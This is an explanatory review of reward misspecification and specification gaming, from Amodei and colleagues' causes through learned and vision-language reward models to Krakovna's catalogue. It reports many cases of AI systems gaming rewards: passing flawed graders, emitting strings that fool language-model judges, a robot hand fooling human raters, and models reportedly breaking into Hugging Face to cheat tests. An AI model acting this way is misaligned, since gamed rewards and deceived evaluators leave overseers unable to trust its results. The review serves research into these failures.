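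A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can add a penalty for it, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list everything the robot might disturb, from electrical sockets to walls. They expected harmful side effects to be more common in complex environments, which contain more things that the objective omits. They also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

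Their most direct remedy is a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures the distance between the current state and the starting state, but an agent with that penalty would also resist changes made by other people or by nature. A better version compares what happens under the agent's policy with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define, though, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really passive. The result also depends on how the designer represents the state. A spinning fan may count as unchanging or as constantly changing. The form of the observation could matter a good deal here, since a comparison of raw pixels would register every turn of the blades.

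They also considered penalising the agent's influence, measured by empowerment, which is roughly how much information the agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. This measure can understate influence. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because it offers a single yes-or-no choice. The penalty can also encourage damage, since an agent that loses points for being able to break a vase might break it at once to remove the option. The paper's other suggestions include learning a penalty that carries over between tasks, and making the agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are probably bad.

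The same gap appears in software that grades language models on office-style tasks. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, added an unrequested change to correct solutions. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request payment from each colleague who has not yet paid their share of a dinner. The grader checked that the right requests existed and that old ones were untouched, but it did not count the new ones, so a run that sent one colleague the same request twice passed. In WorkArena, when the grader ran once after the form was submitted, all 36 runs that filled in an extra field passed. No runs with missing or wrong work passed in either system.

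Abrich wrote these edits by hand after reading the graders' code, so the counts do not measure how often agents make such mistakes. A run with a duplicate gets the same maximum reward as a run without one, so training would not encourage or discourage duplicates. The vase example is worse because breaking the vase saves time, so training would encourage it.

### Why rewards can be hacked

Amodei and colleagues name six general causes of bad objectives. Their list answers the possible objection that each case of reward hacking is just a designer's mistake, to be fixed by more careful design. They believed reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, but they could support this only with arguments and examples, since the first controlled tests came in 2022.

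One cause that Amodei and colleagues list is partially observed goals. An agent in the real world can confirm its success only through imperfect senses. Their cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no messes, so it can earn the reward by closing its eyes. In principle, some reward based on the agent's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it would have to account for what the robot should believe given everything it has seen and done, which usually makes it far too complicated to use. The problem appears when a task moves from a game, whose score is stored in memory, to the real world, where nobody can measure success perfectly. Amodei and colleagues don't tie it to the size of the observation, and a sharper camera would not help if the robot could still point it at the wall.

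"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for experiments in which an agent could distort its own perception, and the 2017 AI Safety Gridworlds include one. The agent has to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes all of them look watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on this task without further training. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible score of 13.26, based on how the tomatoes looked, and a hidden score of 3.41, based on their actual state. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, so the bucket evidently did not inflate its visible score.

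Amodei and colleagues' argument about complicated systems is an analogy with software, and it is their most explicit prediction that scale makes reward problems worse. Just as the number of bugs rises steeply with the size of a program, the chance that some strategy breaks the reward should rise with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies. Their example is Super Mario, where a player can in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game.

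Toromanoff and colleagues found a bug of this kind in the Atari emulator. When the score in Asterix reaches a million, it rolls over and the agent receives a reward of minus one million. Only an agent good enough to score a million points would trigger the bug. Their agents were playing almost perfectly when their recorded scores collapsed to random-looking values. The agents were hurt by the bug and could not exploit it, but it fits the idea that more capable agents expose untested parts of the reward code.

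Goodhart's law, a principle from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. For example, a designer might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach because robots that use more bleach usually clean more. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain, because the correlation came from robots that were trying to clean. CoastRunners is another example if, as OpenAI assumed, people who race well also hit many targets. Amodei and colleagues expected such correlations to break under strong optimisation, so a more capable agent should more easily find ways to earn reward without doing the intended task. This prediction is about how strongly the agent optimises, whether its input is eight numbers or a million.

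Feedback loops are a special case in which the measure amplifies itself. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, people click on them more, and a briefly popular advert ends up permanently on top. Clicks, which were meant to measure how useful an advert is, then mostly reflect what the system has promoted. Amodei and colleagues noted that companies could catch obvious cases in testing, at the cost of some revenue. They worried more about agents that act over long periods, where a loop has more time to build and an agent that has found easy reward has no reason to give it up.

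The last cause, environmental embedding, arises because something physical has to compute the reward. If a sensor counts the score of a board game, an agent with enough reach could tamper with the sensor. Researchers often call this wireheading. The risk grows with the range of things the agent can affect. An Atari agent with 18 joystick actions normally cannot reach the score counter, however detailed its screen. Amodei and colleagues considered wireheading particularly hard to avoid. They were most concerned about rewards that come from a person, since the agent would then have a reason to coerce or harm that person.

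### Learned rewards over high-dimensional spaces

Only one of the six causes, abstract rewards, directly involves dimensionality. A sophisticated reward has to refer to concepts such as a tidy room, which a neural network will probably have to learn from examples. Small, deliberate changes to an input can fool such networks. More broadly, Amodei and colleagues warn that when a learned reward depends on a large number of dimensions, an agent may be able to hack it if the reward takes "pathologically high values" in even one of them.

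The remark concerns the space of reward inputs, which matches the agent's observation space only if the reward network reads the same image as the agent. In the Atari experiments, the reward code read only the score. So the remark does not explain CoastRunners or any other case in this section where people used a game's own points as the reward. It applies when a network computes the reward from an image or text.

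More dimensions can make such a network easier to exploit, because examples constrain a learned reward only in the directions in which they vary. The examples don't determine its output in other directions, and an agent that maximises reward needs just one direction where that output is far too high. As an illustration, if each input independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 0.08 per cent with eight inputs and 94 per cent with 28,224.

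Two things make this less alarming for real images. Neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so a picture can vary in far fewer independent ways than it has pixels. The agent also can't set pixels at will and has to find actions that produce the faulty picture. But faults can also lie in combinations of inputs, which vastly outnumber single inputs. Amodei and colleagues offered their remark as a possibility, with no proof or experiment to show which of these effects is larger.

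Evidence from language models suggests that a fault in the reward is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to exploit it. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that such judges can mark a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer, and that a model in training can learn to produce these strings instead of solving the problem. But it also describes a case where a judge that often accepted such strings was not exploited, while a more accurate judge derived from it was. Training can only reinforce a trick that the model tries, so counting a reward's weak points is a poor way to predict which ones an agent will use.

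### What became of the proposed defences

Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible defences against reward hacking, some already in use, and called them preliminary. One was reward capping, which limits how much the agent can gain but does not stop a robot from closing its eyes. DQN's clipping capped the reward at each step, though for a different purpose. Clipping would not have prevented the CoastRunners loop, which consists of many modest rewards. Amodei and colleagues saw this difficulty and suggested that designers might need to cap the total, as Andre and Teller had done in 1999 with the credits their soccer players earned for approaching and kicking the ball.

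Careful engineering can fix faults that somebody has found, but each check covers only one kind of side effect. Abrich added a check on the number of new records to the graders for the two affected AppWorld task types, and the repaired graders rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. However, the repaired grader for the song-queuing task still accepted an earlier run in which the agent had also started playing the music, which nobody had asked for.

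Amodei and colleagues themselves identified drawbacks in other defences. Combining several rewards helps only if they don't all fail on the same behaviour. A trip wire, which is a deliberate weakness that sets off an alarm when the agent exploits it, may not catch an agent capable enough to recognise it.

Reward pretraining has been used by far the most. The designer fits a reward to examples in advance and then freezes it, so that the agent can't influence it during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now widely used on language models, commonly works this way, with a network fitted to people's preferences. Freezing the network protects it from tampering, but Çağatan and Zhao note that models often learn to exploit its imperfections, earning high reward for incoherent or unwanted text. Amodei and colleagues had warned that freezing a reward also prevents it from learning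 from the mistakes that the agent later uncovers.

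## 2016 to 2020: camera-guided robots and rewards learned from people

A robot arm has no built-in score, unlike an Atari game, where the designer only has to find the score in memory. Anyone who builds a real application has to write a reward. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses benchmarks that come with a reward, and many researchers never have to write one.

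By 2016 deep networks could control real robot arms, and reward misspecification became a practical problem. That year one team trained two arms to open a door, which took about two hours of training. The reward had one term for the distance between the robot's hook and the handle, and another for the difference between the door's angle and the desired one. The designers had to decide what counted as success and find a way to measure it.

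### The Lego brick that turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The agent received a few dozen numbers, with no camera images, giving the angles and speeds of its joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and each brick's distance from the point where the arm's fingertips would meet.

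The agent learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else, because random movements almost never stack bricks. Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded intermediate stages of the task.

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Two more terms rose smoothly as the gripper neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second one.

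The 3 cm rule works only if a brick can't be that high unless the arm is holding it. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues measured from the wrong place on the brick, and the agent collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. In Krakovna and colleagues' retelling, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face by the brick's height, so the agent could get the reward without holding the brick.

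This is an ontological error, because the reward used the height of one point as a proxy for whether the brick was held. The reward code had the brick's exact position, and the agent's input was far smaller than an Atari screen, so neither poor measurement nor a large observation can explain the failure.

In another failed version, the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. In the final design, a stacked brick earns at least twice as much per step as a held one, so holding on is not the best policy. But an agent that has never stacked a brick experiences only the drop in reward from letting go.

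A trained agent stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also found that they could drop the intermediate rewards if they started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an agent they had already trained. Some attempts then began close to the goal, so a reward for stacked bricks alone was enough.

### Positions that only a simulator knows

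Popov and colleagues took the brick positions from the simulator. According to *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), designers usually write reward code that reads such "privileged" state, which the simulator holds but a robot would not normally have. Popov and colleagues note that a real robot would need extra instrumentation to find the bricks.

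Designers can sometimes choose a task that the robot's existing sensors can score. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) describes a real arm that learned to stack Lego blocks in less than two hours. The arm already held the block when it started, and the goal was a position for its hand, which can be calculated from the arm's joint angles. Joint angles are not enough to score a task where the robot must first pick something up, because they don't show where a loose object is.

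A camera is often the robot's only other sensor. An agent can learn to act on camera images much as DQN learned to act on Atari screens. Popov and colleagues mention early results with about 80 per cent success at grasping from raw images. But the reward code also has to use the image to get information that the simulator used to supply.

### Why the distance between two images is a poor reward

A simple approach is to photograph the finished task and reward the robot for making its camera image match the photograph, for example by subtracting one point for each pixel that differs.

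Suppose the image is 64 by 64 pixels and the block covers a 4 by 4 square, or 16 pixels. If the block is in the wrong place, at most 32 pixels differ from the photograph, the 16 where it should be and the 16 where it is. If the arm covers 200 pixels and ends up where it doesn't overlap its position in the photograph, 400 pixels differ.

| Final scene | Pixels changed by the block | Pixels changed by the arm | Reward |
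|---|---|---|---|
| Block on target, arm elsewhere | 0 | 400 | −400 |
| Block untouched, arm posed as in the photograph | 32 | 0 | −32 |

The robot scores much better if it ignores the block and copies the arm's pose. In effect, the reward weights each object by the area it covers, which is an unintended misweighting. Squaring the differences or taking a root of the total would not change which of the two scenes scores higher.

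The reward is also a poor guide for moving the block. If the block is one pixel to the side of its target, 8 pixels differ. The count is 16 at two pixels, 24 at three, and 32 at four or more. A block four pixels from the target therefore gets the same reward as one on the far side of the table, so pushing the block most of the way does not increase the reward.

A higher camera resolution doesn't help. At 128 by 128 pixels, the image has four times as many numbers, but the block and the arm also each cover four times as many pixels, so the rewards become −1,600 and −128, in the same ratio as before. The problem is how little of the image the block takes up, whatever the image's dimension. A designer could have the robot return its arm to a fixed pose before the camera takes the final image, but lighting, shadows and other moving objects can still affect the reward more than a small block does.

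### Rewards learned from comparisons

If nobody can write a rule that recognises success in an image, a network can try to learn one from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a second network, the reward predictor, to supply the agent's reward. While the agent trains, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. The predictor trains on the choices collected so far, and the agent continues training with the updated reward.

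The predictor gives a reward for each moment, but people compare whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), they assume that a person prefers A with probability

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Equal totals give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so that one careless answer doesn't distort the reward too much.

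For Atari games, the reward predictor received the same 28,224-number observation as the agent. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the on-screen score because the predictor could otherwise have learned to read the reward from it.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The results in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Q\*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human comparisons beat a similar agent trained on the score. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, which worked as reward shaping.

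The method also worked where no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a hand-written reward for the same trick, which took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip. That reward multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of terms such as height, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05.

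### Errors that learning removes and errors that it adds

With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to choose weights, such as 0.3 or 0.5 for height, and so can't get them wrong. The designer also doesn't have to list the features, a step that Abbeel and Ng's method required. The reward can also cover behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a good backflip.

A reward learned from video can include only what people notice in the video. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because the people comparing clips couldn't see the forces. If large forces would damage a real robot, a reward learned this way would not account for the damage until it became visible.

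The short clips also limit how far ahead people can judge. Christiano and colleagues told people comparing Atari clips to consider only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got into that situation. An action that looks harmless for two seconds but causes trouble a minute later gets no direct penalty. This resembles a scope error, except that the judgment covers too short a time rather than too small a region.

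OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera. This fooled the people evaluating the videos into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The predictor may have learned exactly what these people approved of, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have confirmed the mistake. The error was to count an object as grasped when it only looked grasped from one angle. This is also an example of what Amodei and colleagues called partially observed goals, although here the people giving the reward had the incomplete view. A sharper image from the same camera would have helped only if it made depth clearer, whereas a second camera to one side would have shown the gap.

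A reward predictor can also go wrong when people's answers are accurate, especially if it stops learning while the agent continues. Christiano and colleagues trained some predictors only on comparisons from the beginning of training, when the agent was still clumsy. As the agent's behaviour changed, these predictors captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

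Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the preference feedback. Later experiments measured how the true reward falls as an agent optimises a fixed predictor harder. If people keep comparing new clips, they can rate an exploit poorly soon after the agent finds it, and the predictor learns to stop rewarding it. This works well in Atari games, where most of what matters is on screen. It would not have caught the hand in front of the camera, because people approved of those clips.

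### Learning from examples of success

Comparing clips throughout training takes a lot of human time. In 2019 Avi Singh and colleagues instead asked people for a modest number of images of the finished task. A network learns to tell these images from the ones the robot produces, and the robot's reward depends on the probability of success the network assigns to an image.

Such a network is trained on only a few examples of success, so the robot may find an image that the network rates as a success even though the task is unfinished. Singh and colleagues therefore had the robot occasionally show a person an image that the network rated as a likely success and ask whether the task was done. These questions targeted false successes because those are the errors a robot can exploit.

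Real robots learned to arrange objects, place books and drape cloth in one to four hours of practice, using only camera images, a tiny fraction of which people labelled. The method avoids the problem of the arm counting for more than the block, provided the example images show the arm in many different places. If the arm is in the same place in every example, the network can learn to recognise the arm rather than the completed task.

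### Learned rewards that depend on the wrong pixels

Mistakes in human answers could alone explain why a learned reward goes wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) ruled this out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* by training reward networks on the true reward, recorded while an expert agent played. They then looked for the parts of the image that most affected the networks' output.

One test used 11-by-11-pixel images of an agent and a goal square. The goal was in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered it. The network received the images before and after each move and learned to output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if not. This rule was always right in training, because the goal disappeared only when the agent covered it.

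Michaud and colleagues then edited the images. When they erased the goal, the network output a reward of about 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the network output about 0, even though the agent was standing on one of the two.

The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues made a similar mistake, but their reward was correct. When a reward network learns the wrong rule and so generalises badly, the agent's reward is misspecified, and even an agent that maximises it perfectly can do the wrong thing.

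In Seaquest, the network relied mostly on the score display, which changes when the agent earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step late, the network relied on the ball's position.

Michaud and colleagues found that these errors did little harm when they used the gridworld network to train agents in a version with two goals. The network's outputs were wrong almost everywhere, but it still gave more reward for reaching a goal than for not reaching one. Agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. As with potential-based bonuses, a reward can have the wrong values and still favour the right policy.

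In Seaquest, with the score display removed, agents trained on the learned reward scored 540, against 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the display present, they scored 712 and 1,746 respectively. Attending to sensible pixels was not enough to make a good reward. In Breakout, the network attended to the ball, but agents trained on the learned reward scored only 142, against 360 for those trained on the true reward.

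Michaud and colleagues describe a case where the gridworld network would fail completely. If the environment contained an object that deleted every goal when touched, the network would reward the agent for touching it. They did not build that environment. Their experiments therefore show that learned rewards can depend on the wrong pixels, but not how often this ruins an agent's behaviour.

### Vision-language models as judges

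By 2026 many researchers had switched to judging robots with vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The model receives an instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and returns a score. One model can judge many tasks and score thousands of attempts without a person watching.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 episodes. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared its ratings with labels that people had checked. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was wrong by 0.69 points on average, and the worst by 1.61. Accuracy varied greatly between robots and scenes. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another.

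They also trained their own model, RoboReward 8B, which had an average error of 0.67. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting the video off early. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues then used different judges to train a real robot on two tasks. The table gives its success rates over 20 trials.

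| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The model with the smaller average error also trained the better robot. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models generally led to better agents.

*RoboReward*'s test videos came from the same collections as its training videos, though with different task descriptions. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, asking only whether each attempt had succeeded. Models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, below the 0.68 of the general model that Lee and colleagues started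 from. Training a judge on robot failures seems to have helped mainly on data like its training data. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, and much worse when it depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks, where a part might stop just short of its hole, no model scored above 0.60. The models also tended to call unclear attempts successful. In one case, a gripper's jaws had never closed, but from one camera some grapes appeared to be between them. Two other cameras showed the grapes still on the table, yet the model, which received all three views, answered that the robot had succeeded. A second camera might have exposed the hand trick in 2017, but here the extra views didn't help because the model failed to reconcile them.

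An agent can exploit this lean towards success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot trained to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) reports that asking a model for a yes or no produced too many false successes. Accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 reduced them substantially. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, so it does not make the model better at telling success from failure.

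Navasardyan and colleagues note that the decisive evidence, such as whether a peg is in its hole, often takes up only a few dozen pixels. They asked one model to find the relevant region and then had a model judge only that part of the video. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 judgements and made 160 correct ones wrong.

A further test examined whether cropping helped by removing irrelevant content or by making the image smaller. With Gemma 4 as the judge, cropping raised accuracy from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the region, which left the image the same size, raised it to 0.784, so most of the gain came from removing irrelevant content.

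### Opening the wrong drawer

A reward model can also mislead an agent while the agent's success rate improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a robot policy that could sometimes open a cabinet's middle drawer and trained it further in simulation, using a reward model called Robometer. The simulator separately recorded which drawer the robot opened.

| Outcome | Robometer's average score before training | Share of attempts before training | Share after training |
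|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 27% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 0.61 | 14% | 25% |
| Other failure | about 0.18 | 69% | 48% |

When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward, the success rate rose to 31 per cent and the rate for the wrong drawer barely changed.

Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, which is the usual test of a reward model. Most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to score low, but Robometer barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one.

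Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for light training that penalises the agent for straying from its starting policy. At first, the share of an outcome grows at a relative rate proportional to

average reward for that outcome − average reward for all attempts.

The average score for all attempts was 0.32. The right drawer scored 0.32 above that average and the wrong one 0.29 above it, so both should become more common at nearly the same relative rate. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common if it scores higher than the attempts it replaces, even if it scores lower than opening the right one. Under stronger training, the highest-scoring outcomes replace the others, and in some runs the success rate fell.

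Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict whether training would make the wrong action more common, based on how they scored the starting policy's attempts. All nine predictions were correct, including seven made before training. In a stacking task, they correctly picked the one arrangement out of three where the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. In that arrangement, the rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

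They also repaired the reward in simulation. After each attempt, their program returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the images again, and gave them to Robometer, so the images no longer showed that the upper drawer had been opened. Before training, attempts that opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one scored 0.19 on average under the repaired reward, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. The repair requires the exact position of every object, privileged information that image-based rewards were supposed to make unnecessary. Policies trained with the repaired reward transferred to a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 11 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent for policies trained with the ordinary Robometer reward.

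## From 2018: the catalogue of specification gaming

For years, researchers shared stories like those of the bicycle and the upside-down Lego brick one at a time. In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collected them in a public spreadsheet. It started with 30 cases, merged from lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and anyone could submit more through a form. Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60.

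One archived copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 cases, the newest from 2021. A later copy, filed under the misleading heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. In one of the 2023 additions, an image generator wrote the words "five tigers" in its picture instead of drawing five tigers. In others, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a user, and a program searching for useful molecules found unrealistic ones that scored well.

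The earlier copy of the catalogue has columns for the title, description, video or image, authors, original source and the person who supplied the case. The later copy splits the description into the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. For a simulated pancake robot, the intended goal is flipping pancakes, the behaviour is throwing the pancake as high as possible, and the misspecified goal is the time the pancake spends off the ground.

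Krakovna includes a case only if the behaviour is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution, but grants that the category is somewhat vague. The list excludes agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, for which DeepMind (2022) started a separate spreadsheet. Krakovna found the list useful in arguments because people shown a single case tend to answer that the designer should just close the loophole, which is less convincing after 50 cases.

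A month before the list came out, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers who breed programs by copying, varying and selecting them. The selection usually follows a fitness function, which serves the same purpose as a reward function. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Some describe badly chosen fitness functions or exploited bugs, while others describe surprising but legitimate solutions or resemblances to living things. Of the 62 cases in the earlier copy of Krakovna's list, 14 come from this collection.

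### Scores that stand in for the goal

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks. To get them to walk, he scored their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. When a pole topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height, so over ten seconds a 10-metre pole averages half a metre per second and a 20-metre pole averages twice that. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

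Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into towers and didn't move. Krcah then scored them by how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It toppled head first, swinging its foot into the air, and scored nearly ten times higher than before without jumping.

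GenProg, which repairs programs by evolution, used the number of tests passed as its fitness function. When the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list.

None of these exploits needed rich observations, since a tower can fall without sensing anything. They depended more on the range of things the system could change. A creature with a fixed, short body, for example, could not have scored well by being tall. In another GenProg experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores.

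Krakovna noted that no agent on the list had taken control of its reward channel, probably because agents' actions were too limited, although deleting the answer files comes close to doing so. Agents have since gained much wider access to computers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

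### Simulator bugs

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring them higher for putting less force on the plane and pilot. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the simulator's force value overflowed to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their undersides then sank into the ground between steps, and the force the simulator used to push them out made them drift quickly.

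In the best-known case of this kind, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*) trained teams of hiders and seekers to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider received 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Using objects earned no reward. The agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and the hiders had the first 40 per cent of each game to prepare.

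After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after 10 million more the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't known its environment allowed some of these strategies.

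The list records three more exploits from the same project. Hiders forced ramps out of the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, a hider took a box and ran away endlessly. The published version of the game discourages this with a 10-point penalty for going too far outside the play area.

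These agents received the positions and speeds of the objects and agents in view, the sizes of boxes and 30 distance readings instead of images. This was far fewer numbers than the 28,224 that DQN received. The amount of training mattered much more than the size of the input, because surfing appeared only after hundreds of millions of games. When Baker and colleagues varied how much experience went into each network update, runs with the two smallest batches never learned to lock the ramps away.

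In one experiment, they varied the number of inputs to the reward. They replaced the hide-and-seek reward with a bonus for reaching situations the agent had rarely visited. When the bonus counted only box positions, the agent moved around and handled the boxes a lot. When it also counted rotation and speed, or used the full observation, box movement fell substantially. With more variables, there are more ways for a situation to be new, so the agent can collect the bonus without doing anything a person would find interesting. This is evidence that adding inputs can make a reward a worse guide, although the reward here was an exploration bonus, not a score that an agent exploited.

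A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a network that played the Atari game Q\*bert from the screen's pixels. After the network finished the first level in a particular way, the game failed to move on, the platforms blinked, and the score rose to nearly a million, against a previous best of about 24,000. The network used the pixels to play, but the opportunity came from a bug in the game's own code, which a sequence of moves triggered.

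Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant even to real applications, which have no such bugs, because the underlying fault is a false assumption about how the world works. For example, the designer of a traffic system might unconsciously assume that the routing software has no security holes.

### Missing constraints

Sometimes the score measures the right outcome, but the designer has left out a condition that seemed too obvious to state.

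| Task | Unstated condition | What the system found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a set of lenses | The lenses are a practical size | A design twice as good as the supposed best, with one lens over 20 metres thick |
| Score against a goalkeeper in simulated football | The goal comes from the current play | Kick the ball out, so that the goalkeeper has to throw it in and leaves the goal open |
| Slide a block to a target position on a table | The table stays where it is | Move the table |
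| Walk to a goal | The legs are of ordinary length | Grow very long legs and fall onto the goal |

Lehman and colleagues explain that experts don't think to exclude solutions they would consider ridiculous. William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

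The walker with long legs could exploit the missing condition only because its designer let it change its own body. Similarly, the arm would have had to push the block if it couldn't move the table. Extra actions clearly made the exploits possible in these cases, but the entries give no evidence that extra observations did.

### Fooled sensors and judges

A hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and rewarded it for speed while penalising hits on its bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers at the back. The reward code received no signal from rear collisions, which another sensor would have detected.

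The list also includes learned reward models that take whole images as input. One robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from a network trained to recognise images of success. The robot found an odd arm movement that made the network output a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still in the wrong place. The network had not been trained on failures of that kind. In the Atari game Hero, an agent with a learned reward kept firing shots that narrowly missed a spider, because the reward model rewarded shots that looked likely to hit. Both cases fit Amodei and colleagues' warning about learned rewards over high-dimensional inputs, but neither includes a comparison with a reward model that used fewer inputs.

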